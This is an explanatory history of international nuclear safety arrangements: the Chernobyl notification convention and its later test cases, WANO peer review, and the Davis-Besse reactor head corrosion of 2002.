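Investigators still disagree about whether the surge began with the rods or with steam that formed as the pumps slowed. In either case, the other then made it worse. In 1990 the institute that had designed the rods argued that their effect alone was too small to damage the fuel, so something else, perhaps trouble with the pumps, must have contributed. Shteynberg's commission was not persuaded, because the calculations were too sensitive to their assumptions to support such a firm conclusion. Changing the assumed starting distribution of power by 20% could change the number of fuel assemblies that reached the point of destruction from 5 to 40. INSAG did not choose between the two explanations and said the choice hardly mattered, since either fault could have caused the accident.

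The crew's conduct is more hotly disputed. INSAG still called their critical actions "most ill judged". They had let the margin fall below its limit, and when they could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge that night, rejected this judgment in Nuclear Engineering International. He wrote that if a reactor can explode in operating conditions that staff cannot avoid, the only answer is to prohibit its operation.

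Dyatlov was defending himself, and his argument does not excuse carrying on with the test. But Shteynberg's commission described how a crew could have reached a similar state without breaking any rule. In its example, the reactor was at full power with a margin of 26 rods, which the procedures allowed, and a fault made the automatic system cut the power to 200 or 300 megawatts. About an hour later, xenon could have brought the margin below 15. The crew would then have had to shut the reactor down, and inserting the rods could have set off the same accident.

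## The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a state to warn others quickly if an accident may send dangerous radioactive material across its borders. Governments wrote and adopted it within five months of the Chernobyl accident, because the Soviet Union had given its neighbours no warning and they had detected the radiation with their own instruments. Its main weakness is that the state where the accident happens decides whether it is serious enough to report.

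### How other countries found out

On the morning of 28 April 1986, two days after the Chernobyl explosion, a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected contamination on an employee's shoes. Kyiv Post's *The discovery* puts this at half past seven, while a log published by Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, puts it at nine. The staff suspected their own reactors, but by ten they had found all three clean. According to a Swedish chronology held by the National Security Archive, the people who set off the monitors at the gate had crossed open ground to get there. Rain over parts of Sweden the day before had probably brought the radioactive material down.

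Forsmark sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away, although the radioactivity had come from another country. Instruments along the Swedish east coast and in Finland soon showed high readings too. Early measurements by Sweden's defence research institute ruled out an atmospheric bomb test, as Jensen and Lindhe recount in *Monitoring the fallout*. The wind had been blowing from the south-east, which pointed to the Soviet Union.

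That evening the Soviet news agency TASS announced that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen, 1986) called the statement unprecedented. But the announcement was only a few sentences long and did not give the time of the accident, the size of the release or any forecast of where the material would go.

A warning on 26 April would have let Swedish authorities send out monitoring teams before the rain brought down fallout from the cloud. Farmers could have kept cows off fresh grass, since cows that eat contaminated grass pass radioactive iodine into their milk. Officials could also have prepared iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid best if people take them before exposure or shortly afterwards.

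### From accident to treaty in six months

The United States proposed an agreement on notification in 1981, but other governments were not ready for one. By early 1985 the IAEA had guidelines on reporting accidents. The Soviet Union had helped draft them but did not follow them after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. When reporters later asked what difference a treaty would have made, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

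Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and drafted two treaties, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. The IAEA's member states adopted both by consensus on 26 September, and 50 countries signed them at once. The notification treaty needed the consent of only three states, so it came into force on 27 October (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). Argentina's expert thought the low number was a worrying sign of the interests behind the treaty, but it let governments bring the treaty into force while they still had the public's attention.

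The experts who drafted the convention disagreed most over whether it should cover accidents involving nuclear weapons. The record of their last session, in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), shows that India, France, Japan and several others wanted states to report any accident that could affect other countries, whatever its source. The American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, for reasons of national security, and argued that the hazard was too small to justify detailed obligations. India's expert replied that if weapons accidents were so unlikely, nuclear-armed countries would have almost nothing to report.

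On the last day the experts agreed to add Article 3, which says that states "may notify" others of accidents outside the treaty's main scope. At the September meeting all five recognised nuclear-weapon states made a political promise to disclose any weapons accident likely to affect a neighbour. France had already said that a state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger its security.

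### What a state has to do

Article 1 covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes military reactors such as those in submarines. It also covers fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioactive sources used in medicine, industry, farming and research, and power sources in spacecraft. The full list is in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

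An accident at one of these places triggers the duty to notify only if it meets three conditions. It must have released radioactive material or be likely to, the material must have crossed a border or be able to, and the release must be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The treaty sets no numerical threshold for this significance.

The Dutch expert pointed out that the state with the accident would decide both what was significant and how likely another country was to be affected. Italy refused to join the consensus on Article 1 for much the same reason. Italy, Austria and Switzerland had proposed also requiring a state to notify others whenever it took emergency measures to protect its own population. The Swiss expert argued that neighbours could then prepare in case the wind changed. Opponents said the proposal went beyond what the IAEA's board had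 asked the experts to do. The Dutch accepted the final text on the understanding that an accident needing an extensive emergency response outside the plant would count anyway, but Article 1 contains no such rule.

Once the duty applies, the state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what has happened, when and where. The treaty sets no deadline in hours. The state must then promptly send whatever it knows about the likely cause, the amount and composition of the release, the height it reached, the weather, radiation measurements and steps to protect the public. It must also keep this information up to date. The IAEA immediately passes the first notice to all its members and supplies the details to any member that asks.

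A state can require that the details it provides stay confidential. According to Argentina's expert, this clause began as a promise that recipients would use the information only to protect health, not for political or commercial purposes. The final version is closer to the restrictions the Swiss government placed on the Beznau report.

The convention sets no penalty for notifying late. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins.

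### Contact points, exercises and the event scale

Every member names a contact point that must be reachable at all hours. Since 2005 the IAEA has run an Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, and governments file their reports through a secure website. The agency also runs exercises. The simplest check whether the contact points answer. The largest, held every three to five years, simulate a severe accident at a real plant, as one did at Romania's Cernavodă plant in June 2025.

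The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly Western governments, introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 to help the public understand how serious an event is. The scale is separate from the treaty. It runs from 1 to 7, with each level roughly ten times worse than the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Three Mile Island is rated 5 and Chernobyl 7.

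The country where a nuclear event occurs rates its severity, often before it has good information. Japan rated the Fukushima Daiichi accident level 4 on 12 March 2011, level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April. Neighbouring countries would be unwise to wait for a rating before acting, and a state may have to notify them before it can rate the event.

### Fukushima, 2011

After a tsunami cut off power and cooling at Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011, a large release soon became likely, so the duty to notify applied. Japan met its most urgent requirement by telling the IAEA about the emergency the same day. It did less well at supplying details, and within days the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, was publicly asking for fuller and faster information, although Japan's government was itself struggling to find out what was happening inside the reactors.

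On 4 April the plant's operator began releasing thousands of tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea to make room for much more contaminated water. South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it beforehand. Japan could reasonably argue that the water posed no significant danger abroad and that the treaty therefore did not require a warning. But its neighbours had no chance to assess the danger before the release began.

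### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel, but no government reported an accident. A damaged reactor would have released many other substances as well, so the likely source was a plant that handled used fuel.

France's radiation safety institute calculated from weather data and the measurements that the ruthenium came from somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. In 2019 a large international group of scientists concluded that the most likely source was Mayak, a Russian plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses used fuel. Rosatom, the state company that owns Mayak, denied that there had been an accident.

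If the scientists are right, whether Russia broke the treaty depends on how one reads Article 1. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could argue that the release had no significance for their safety. But the French institute also estimated that a release of this size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres of the source. Under the Dutch reading of 1986, an accident on that scale could require notification even if the cloud proved harmless abroad. Russia has the better legal argument under the literal text, but that does little to excuse its silence while other governments searched for the source.

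### The explosion near Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. Radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk rose briefly. Rosatom said its staff had been working on an engine with an isotope power source, while American officials believed the accident involved a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

If the device contained a reactor, the treaty covered it, because Article 1 includes reactors wherever they are. An isotope source in a military engine is less clearly covered, since the treaty mentions isotopes only for civilian uses and for power in space. In either case, no other country is known to have received a significant amount of radiation. Russia therefore probably had no duty to notify, although it could have done so voluntarily under Article 3. Outsiders cannot be sure, because Russia kept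 secret the facts that would settle the question.

### Ukrainian plants under occupation

Russian troops held the Chernobyl site for about five weeks in early 2022. Ukraine's regulator kept reporting to the IAEA, although it had no direct contact with the staff there for part of that time.

The Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russia has held since March 2022, is a longer test of the convention. Its six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling. On 25 November 2026 the plant lost all outside power for the 28th time in the war, according to Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026). Four emergency diesel generators started, and two were later switched off to save diesel. The plant had ten outside power lines before the war and now depends on one, according to The Insider's *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных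 генераторов* (2026).

These power cuts have not led to a known release, so they have probably not triggered the duty to notify. But the duty would apply before any radioactive material escaped if the generators were about to run out of fuel and a dangerous release became likely. The treaty covers facilities under a state's "jurisdiction or control". Ukraine has legal jurisdiction over the plant and Russia controls it, so on a plain reading both would have to give warning.

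In practice other countries rely on IAEA staff stationed at the plant, whose findings the agency publishes in reports such as *Update 261* (2024). This is better than choosing between the two governments' accounts. But Russia's foreign ministry has said the team is there only with Russia's consent and for as long as Russia considers its stay justified, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The team also does not learn everything. At the end of October 2026 the IAEA had received no information about new diesel deliveries since March.

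### Can a government still hide an accident?

In September 1986 Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, said his government had been slow to disclose Chernobyl because it had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. A government could offer the same excuse under the treaty, but it would have been much harder to use under the Italian, Austrian and Swiss proposal. Because the Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on the afternoon of 27 April, the proposal would have required them to warn other countries by then, a day before the alarm at Forsmark.

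The American expert defended the final text by arguing that the state where the accident happens knows most about it, and that making one state responsible avoids confusion in a crisis. This is a good reason for that state to send the warning, but it does not explain why the state should have so much freedom to decide when a warning is due. In 1987 the European Community adopted a stricter rule, which requires a member state to notify the others when it intends to take measures to protect its population. The experts in Vienna had rejected this rule, but it was evidently workable, at least among governments that trusted one another.

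Defenders of the treaty can also reply that accidents have become much harder to conceal. Many countries built automatic radiation monitoring networks after Chernobyl, and the organisation that watches for nuclear tests samples the air for radioactive particles at stations around the world. A government that expects others to detect a release has a strong reason to report it first. The ruthenium case partly supports this argument, since instruments detected a release far too small to hurt anyone at that distance.

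Instruments abroad detect a radioactive cloud only when it arrives, too late for an early warning, and they can't show what is still inside the damaged plant. Stations inside the country depend on its cooperation. After the Nyonoksa explosion, several Russian stations in the test-ban network stopped sending data. The convention does not oblige affected countries to share their measurements, an omission that Argentina's expert criticized in 1986. In 2017 governments pooled their readings voluntarily when the IAEA asked. Monitoring has made it very difficult to hide an accident as large as Chernobyl for long, but a government can still keep quiet during the first day or two, when a warning is most useful.

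### Warning neighbours and learning from accidents

The convention is meant to help people downwind of an accident, and it does much less for engineers who run similar reactors. A state has to report the cause of an accident only where it is relevant to the release of radioactive material across borders. In 1986 the Soviet Union could have met that requirement by reporting that a reactor had exploded and was burning, without mentioning the control rods' role in the explosion.

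Governments discussed the causes of the accident separately from the treaty, at the August meeting in Vienna where the Soviet delegation left out the fault in the reactor's control rods. According to the IAEA, at the September session that adopted the treaty, governments thanked the Soviet experts for "valuable information for understanding the accident".

Most precursors would not trigger the treaty. The stuck valve at Beznau in 1974 sent no dangerous material abroad, and engineers measured the rod fault in 1983 while starting up new reactors, not during an accident. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments report on the safety of their plants and review one another's reports. But its preamble reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state with jurisdiction over the plant (Centre for International Law, *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 1994).

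The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency had been collecting reports of smaller events since the early 1980s through a voluntary Incident Reporting System. A UK government account of an international meeting later that decade noted that data from different countries still had to be made compatible. Until this was done, an engineer looking for earlier cases of a fault could easily miss one that another country had described differently.

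## WANO and international peer review

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does for plants around the world much of what INPO does in the United States. Through WANO, the companies that run nuclear plants send experienced staff to inspect one another's sites and share reports of events that other plants could learn from. They founded WANO in Moscow on 15 May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident, while the Cold War still divided them. WANO now has more than 125 members with more than 460 reactors, according to the history on its website.

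### The founding in Moscow

Lord Marshall, a physicist who chaired Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, led the effort and became WANO's first chairman. He promoted nuclear power energetically, and in 1984 he helped stage a train crash to show that a nuclear waste flask would survive it. After Chernobyl he spent much of his time repairing the industry's image, according to a catalogue of his papers by the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024).

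Nearly all of the world's 150 or so nuclear operators, from 31 countries, came to Moscow to sign the charter. "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us," Marshall told them, according to that day's Los Angeles Times report, *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. The founders wanted to prevent accidents and improve the industry's reputation. They planned to exchange information faster, build a shared database and put the staff of different plants in direct contact (The Christian Science Monitor's *NUCLEAR EXPERTS UNITE TO PREVENT FUTURE ACCIDENTS* (1989)).

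The British government sent no representatives, and the following month a minister told Parliament that WANO was "independent of Government" (Hansard, 1989). That was only partly true, because the state owned the Soviet plants and Marshall's company. But operators could now discuss pumps and procedures without the diplomats, who had spent the summer of 1986 arguing over the wording of the notification treaty.

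One of WANO's first goals was for operating staff from every Soviet nuclear plant to visit a Western one, which they had rarely been able to do, and for Westerners to visit every Soviet plant. The members achieved this within two years, and many plants formed lasting partnerships, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. The visits also let Western companies see reactors where another accident could have turned their own customers against nuclear power.

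The founders set up centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, with a small coordinating office in London, rather than a single headquarters. They probably could not have reached agreement otherwise. Soviet operators would have found it hard to accept inspectors sent by an American or British headquarters, and American utilities would not have taken instructions from Moscow. Slides by WANO show that each centre answers to a governing board from its own region as well as to the London office. This structure made it easier for everyone to join, but harder for the London office to insist that every region be equally strict.

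### How a review works

The first review team went to the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992. Paks was a good place to try peer review because it had Soviet-designed reactors in a country that had recently left the Soviet bloc, so engineers from both East and West had a reason to be interested.

WANO described its 200th review, at the South Ukraine plant in June and July 2003, in its members' magazine. The reviewers came from Russia, Ukraine, Bulgaria, France, Pakistan, Finland and the United States. Alexander Brovkov, a deputy chief engineer at the plant, had joined a review of the Balakovo plant in Russia in May, and he told his colleagues what the reviewers would expect. The staff then "worked hard to prepare", he told WANO (2003). Much of the benefit of a review may come from such preparation, but it also means that reviewers don't see the plant on an ordinary day.

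The WANO reviewers spent two weeks on site. They work much as INPO's do, watching people and comparing what they see with written objectives. They look for patterns that might explain several small problems, and note what the plant does well so that other plants can copy it.

At South Ukraine the team praised the mechanical and electrical workshops but found problems in areas that managers had thought were under control. These included fire protection, which the deputy director had been "quite sure" was robust, and keeping stray objects out of equipment. The team also persuaded the plant to reconsider how its workers handled low-level radioactive waste. This account relies on what managers chose to tell a WANO magazine, so it is bound to be flattering. Still, the fire protection finding is the kind of problem that a plant's own staff can overlook because they see it every day.

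At the end of a peer review, the team presents its findings to the plant's managers with a senior WANO representative present. The operator then receives a confidential report. WANO returns between full reviews to see what the plant has done about the findings. If the operator has not acted, WANO writes special reports and can eventually confront the company's board.

Reviews were voluntary and spread slowly. In 1999 WANO challenged every plant to host one by 2005, and then at least one every six years. Some plants missed the 2005 target, but all had hosted a review by the end of 2009. Even on the six-year schedule, a two-week visit covered less than 1% of a plant's operating time. WANO shortened the interval to four years after Fukushima.

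New plants now get a separate review before their first chain reaction. WANO carried out the first of these in 2003, at Khmelnytskyi and Rivne in Ukraine. The World Nuclear Association justifies these reviews by noting that many incidents happen in a plant's first months, when people used to building it have to learn to run it, and the reactor destroyed at Three Mile Island was almost new.

WANO also reviews the companies that own the plants. In July 2001 British Energy, which ran eight British nuclear stations, became the first operator outside North America to host a corporate review. The reviewers named six areas for improvement. In June 2003 they returned and found that the company was working on the right problems but was not seeing significant improvement. British Energy had come close to financial collapse between the two visits, so its case is hard to generalise from, but it shows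 that a company can invite and accept criticism yet change very little in two years. British Energy then brought in experienced operators from outside to work alongside its managers.

### Event reports and performance indicators

After an event, the operator writes a report and sends it to its regional centre. The centre checks that the report is clear and complete and distributes it to all members. If an event is serious and other plants may need to act at once, the operator can send an Event Notification Report before it knows the cause. An Event Analysis Report follows when the investigation is finished. Members or regional centres can also write an Event Topic Report on several events with something in common.

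Nobody told Chernobyl's crews about the 1975 accident at Leningrad. Under WANO's system, other operators should hear about such an event directly from the plant, but they still depend on the plant to describe it honestly. If Leningrad had reported the official explanation, a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, engineers elsewhere would have checked their fuel channels and not their control rods.

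If WANO sees a wider danger, it issues a Significant Operating Experience Report with recommendations for all members. These carry the same weight as recommendations from a peer review, and reviewers check whether a plant has followed them. The reports thus cover the last two of the six steps a warning has to pass through, which ordinary event reports leave to the receiver. WANO published the first one in 1998, nine years after its founding.

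WANO issued one of these reports six days after the Fukushima accident began, but its report on the corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse dates from 2003, the year after workers found the corrosion. The difference is partly reasonable, since telling plants to check their emergency equipment takes less analysis than explaining how a company missed a problem for years.

WANO has also collected performance indicators since 1990. They include the share of time a plant can produce electricity, the radiation dose its workers receive, and the number of unplanned automatic scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, or about 80% of a year. The common definitions let a plant in Korea compare itself with one in Spain. WANO has published worldwide results, but outsiders cannot look up each plant's full results.

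Good performance figures can make the people who run a plant careless. Mike Harrison, a manager at Britain's Sizewell B plant, wrote in WANO's magazine in 2003 that the more significant recent events had generally happened at plants with a long record of good performance. He warned that any plant with ten good years behind it was probably at risk. This evidence is fairly weak, because a large share of plants had good records by 2003 and many of the events would be expected to happen at them anyway. But he also pointed out that managers had usually missed or overlooked signs of trouble, and good indicators can make that problem worse.

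### Three channels through governments

The IAEA has offered its own inspections since 1982, four years before Chernobyl. An Operational Safety Review Team, or OSART, spends about three weeks at a plant and compares it with the IAEA's safety standards. It reviews many of the same areas as a WANO team, including radiation protection, safety culture and emergency planning. The main differences are that a government has to request the visit and the team can include regulatory staff. The IAEA normally makes the report public after 90 days unless the government objects. A smaller team returns about a year and a half after the first visit.

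The IAEA had completed nearly 200 OSART missions by late 2017, far too few to cover every plant regularly. Governments request the missions and choose which plants the teams visit, so a government with something to hide can avoid a review by not requesting one.

The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency run the Incident Reporting System, in which a coordinator in each country, usually at the regulator, picks out events that could interest engineers elsewhere. Participating countries can read the full reports, and the two agencies publish summaries every few years. Because a report usually comes from a regulator, it may describe failings that an operator would rather leave out. But more people handle each report before anyone abroad sees it, and a coordinator who is short of time may send very few.

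The Convention on Nuclear Safety came into force in 1996. Each member government writes a national report on how it meets its obligations in areas such as siting, design, staffing and emergency plans. Other governments read the report and send written questions, which the reporting government answers at a meeting every three years. The treaty relies on the parties' common interest in safety and has no penalties. In 2017 all the national reports became public for the first time.

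A national report covers a whole country, so it is unlikely to reveal one badly run plant. It is more useful for questions that operators cannot settle, such as whether the regulator has enough money and independence. Until 1984, the Soviet body that supervised nuclear safety had little independence because it was a division of a ministry.

| Channel | Who reviews | Who sees the result | What happens to a poor performer |
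|---|---|---|---|
| WANO peer review | Staff from other operators | The operator and WANO | Follow-up visits, special reports and finally a confrontation with the company's board |
| OSART mission | An IAEA team, sometimes with regulators' staff | The government and operator, then usually the public | A follow-up visit, with no penalty |
| Incident Reporting System | Nobody reviews the plant; governments report selected events | Participating countries, with summaries for the public | Nothing |
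| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Other governments | Other governments, and the public where reports are published | Questions and criticism at the review meeting |

### What WANO cannot do

WANO has less power over its members than INPO has. INPO deals with companies under one regulator and one legal system, and its grades affect their insurance premiums. WANO's members work under more than 30 regulators and many different insurance arrangements. Some are part of the state, so confronting their boards may mean confronting a government. Expulsion would be a poor sanction, because WANO would lose contact with the plant that most needed watching.

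WANO was also small. Before its 2011 reforms, it had about 130 staff worldwide, or about 0.3 per reactor. INPO had planned for about 200 in the United States alone.

WANO depends on operators' willingness to report events. At a general meeting in Berlin in 2003, its chairman, Hajimu Maeda, welcomed a steady increase in event reports. But speakers also said that some plants were losing the motivation to learn from others, especially those that had run for a long time without serious trouble, and that deregulated electricity markets had put severe pressure on costs. Sig Berg, WANO's managing director, said members should be concerned if any of them was not taking part. Nobody outside WANO can say how uneven the reporting was, because the reports are confidential. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, since a plant that sends few reports may be unusually safe or may not be reporting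 all its events.

The pressure behind WANO's reviews also varies by region. In the United States, INPO represents WANO and reviews plants on its behalf, and it can put far more pressure on them than WANO can. WANO has also accepted INPO's reviews of companies as equivalent to its own (WANO's *Press Releases*). Elsewhere, the regional centre usually has no such body behind it. Reviewers worked outside their own regions early on, as the team at South Ukraine did, but no two centres carried out a joint review until February 2017, when the Paris and Moscow centres reviewed Rivne.

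The most awkward limit of WANO's reviews was that, until 2011, they covered how people ran a plant but left its design and site to others. Both faults that destroyed the reactor at Chernobyl, in the accident that led to WANO's founding, were design faults. If WANO had existed in 1985, a visiting team might have noticed that crews treated the minimum number of control rods as optional, which would have been very useful. It probably would not have asked how the rods would affect the reactor if they were all inserted from their highest position.

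WANO's founders had some excuse for emphasizing operation over design. In 1989 the IAEA's main published account of Chernobyl still put most of the blame on the crew. Operators also know more about operation than about design, and vendors regard design information as commercially valuable. But this emphasis meant that the engineers most likely to notice a dangerous design on a visit were not told to look for one.

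### Should the reviews be public?

World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* reported in 2009 that WANO considers its strict code of confidentiality essential to open and honest exchange. The main argument for confidentiality, which INPO's defenders also make, is that staff admit mistakes more readily in private. Visiting reviewers also want to be invited back, and they would probably soften their criticism if they expected the public to read it.

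Critics can reply, as they do about INPO, that people who live near a plant cannot find out whether its owner has ignored a warning. WANO reviews every plant but publishes none of the results, so outsiders can hardly tell how much good it does. The founders' hope of improving the industry's image makes the problem worse, because it gives members a reason to publicise only good news.

When WANO's leaders speak of openness, as they often do, they mostly mean openness within the industry. The theme of the Berlin meeting was "openness and transparency", and Maeda called in his speech for more of it between WANO and the utilities. Tom Mitchell, who chaired WANO for six years from 2019, said it works best when operators can talk to one another directly. In World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*, his successor, José Gago, said he expected the old debate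 about a higher public profile for WANO to return but saw no change coming.

The IAEA's OSART missions are the best available evidence that publishing a review's findings need not ruin the review. Governments have kept inviting the teams even though the IAEA usually publishes their findings. This evidence is only moderate, because a government can choose its better plants for review and can block a report's publication. Staff may also say less to a team that includes regulators, and nobody has compared what staff at the same plant told OSART and WANO teams.

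The argument for secrecy is much stronger for what individual people say and for the first, uncertain reports of an event than for whether an operator has carried out a recommendation after four years. WANO could publish the date of each plant's last review and the number of recommendations still outstanding without exposing anyone who had spoken frankly. Operators would dislike having a high number published, which would give them a reason to carry out the recommendations.

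### Russia, Ukraine and WANO since 2022

Ukraine's nuclear plants had belonged to the Moscow Centre since 1989. Energoatom, which runs the operating plants, was already leaving before the full-scale invasion. According to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*, it agreed in October 2019 that the Paris Centre would handle its peer reviews from 2022, and the chairman of the Moscow Centre also signed the agreement.

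Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 31 March WANO's board transferred Energoatom to WANO's Paris centre with all 15 of its reactors, including the six at occupied Zaporizhzhia (*World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022)). European regulators have since called Energoatom Zaporizhzhia's only legitimate licensee (World Nuclear News, *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership*). But even after the transfer, the Paris centre can hardly send a team to review a plant that Russia controls.

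The Chernobyl plant, which no longer produces electricity, has a separate operator. It got formal approval to move to Paris in July 2022. Its managers said that the invasion and the seizure of their site had made it impossible to stay with Moscow, and that the Moscow Centre's failure to condemn Russia's conduct was the last straw (Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022)). Slovakia also left the Moscow Centre for Paris in protest at the war, according to a blog post by Nanias, in *WANO pre jadrových vedcov?*

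The silence was predictable. Vasily Aksenov, who became the Moscow Centre's director in 2015, had spent nearly twenty years working for Russian state nuclear companies, according to his WANO biography. Russia had made it a crime in March 2022 to discredit its army, so a regional centre in Russia could not have spoken freely even if its staff had wanted to. In 1989 a Moscow office had helped bring in Soviet operators, and the founders had little reason to plan for one member's government seizing another member's plant.

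Governments suspended Russia from the Nuclear Energy Agency with effect from 11 May 2022 (Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended*), but WANO kept its Russian members and its Moscow Centre. Mitchell was proud that the industry had "remained united" during his years as chairman, although Chernobyl's managers had left the Moscow Centre over its silence.

There is still a good argument for keeping Russia in WANO. All of Ukraine's working reactors are VVERs, the Soviet type of pressurized-water reactor, and Russia runs more VVERs than any other country. If a Russian crew finds a dangerous fault in one, crews in Ukraine, Finland, Hungary and the Czech Republic need to know about it. Expelling Russia would have punished its operators, but it would also have cut off warnings to everyone else.

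### Present plans

WANO, which has relied mainly on a full review every few years, is moving toward continuous monitoring. In 2023 it introduced digital tools meant to show members each plant's current performance and trend, and its staff now have more regular contact with operators. INPO has made a similar change. If the change works, declining standards at a plant should no longer go unnoticed for years, although continuous monitoring depends heavily on what information the plant's operator chooses to send.

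More than 400 people from 38 countries came to WANO's general meeting in Tokyo in late September 2026. Chief executive Naoki Chigusa told them that data analysis and artificial intelligence were changing how WANO and its members monitor performance, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026). Members also discussed small modular reactors, whose owners may never have run a nuclear plant. WANO has created new membership types for such newcomers.

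Much of the growth is in China, and WANO plans a fifth regional centre in Shanghai, in three stages. The first is a branch of about 40 people controlled by the London office, and the second is a support centre that can also help other regions. In the third, the members vote on whether to make it a full regional centre (World Nuclear News' *WANO to open branch office in China*). A full centre would put reviewers close to China's many new reactors, but the London office would then have to persuade a fifth regional board whenever it wanted every plant held to the same standard.

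## The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse in 2002

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked tube on top of the reactor at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid. Acid had corroded through more than six inches of steel, and only a thin lining still held back the water around the core. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island. By then American operators had INPO, risk assessment and two decades of shared event reports, and engineers had written about this danger about ten years earlier.

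### How the acid made the hole

The lid, or reactor head, was 18 feet across and weighed 80 tons. Sixty-nine metal tubes called nozzles, each about four inches wide, passed through it to the machinery that raised and lowered the control rods. The nozzles were made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion but can slowly crack under stress in hot water. The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the chain reaction.

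A small leak usually does little harm, because the water flashes into steam and leaves dry crystals that hardly attack steel. But if some of the water stays liquid beneath the crystals, evaporation concentrates the acid in it. Tests showed that the concentrated acid could eat away as much as four inches of carbon steel a year. At that rate it would go through the Davis-Besse head in about 20 months, less than the two years between refuellings.

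The worst leak came from a long crack in nozzle 3. FirstEnergy, the plant's operator, later calculated that the nozzle had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, or 36 gallons a day. The NRC allowed forty times as much unidentified leakage from the whole reactor circuit. NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years.

The stainless-steel lining was meant to protect the head from corrosion, not to hold pressure. It was less than a third of an inch thick, and water pressed on it at about 2,150 pounds per square inch. That is a force of about 20 tonnes over 20 square inches, the low end of the estimates of the cavity's area. The lining had bulged slightly and begun to crack. The repair crew found the cavity only because nozzle 3 tipped sideways as they withdrew their machine, and *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes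 the discovery as a matter of chance.

If the lining had burst, the crew would have needed emergency cooling to keep the core under water. In May 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after the shutdown in February 2002, though the agency knew little about how fast the cracks were growing. It also estimated that the chance of core damage had risen by about six in a thousand. That figure also allowed for faults in the emergency cooling, because engineers had found during the shutdown that debris from a burst could have clogged the intake through which the pumps reuse spilled water. A burst would have been a serious accident, but the plant would probably have avoided a meltdown.

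### Bugey, and two ways of responding

In 1991 a nozzle on the third reactor at Bugey, in eastern France, leaked during a pressure test. The reactor had been running for only about ten years. French regulators worried that a nozzle might break off and that leaking acid might corrode the head. They required the operator to remove the insulation and examine every head at each refuelling, and to test nozzles with eddy currents, which can reveal a crack before it leaks. The operator had to repeat the tests more often where they found signs of cracking, and soon found it cheaper to replace whole heads. Japan replaced the heads it considered most likely to crack before any had cracked.

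American companies and the NRC studied the same event and chose to look for leaks rather than cracks. In 1993 the reactor owners' groups argued that a leaking nozzle would leave visible boric acid well before the head became dangerously weak, and the NRC agreed, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. The argument had some support, because a crack running along a nozzle cannot make it break off, and tests at Point Beach in Wisconsin had found no cracks after 23 years of operation. In 1996 the industry's trade association estimated that a leak would take more than six years to use up the head's safety margin. It concluded that the issue was mainly economic, but the NRC did not accept this.

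The American approach relied on inspectors being able to see the reactor head. At Davis-Besse, a steel structure and insulation covered it, and inspectors had to look through 18 openings, each five inches by seven. For over a decade, FirstEnergy delayed a modification that would have improved the view, mainly because of its cost. Companies with Babcock & Wilcox reactors were also supposed to clean off old deposits so that new leaks would be visible, but the NRC didn't check whether Davis-Besse was doing this.

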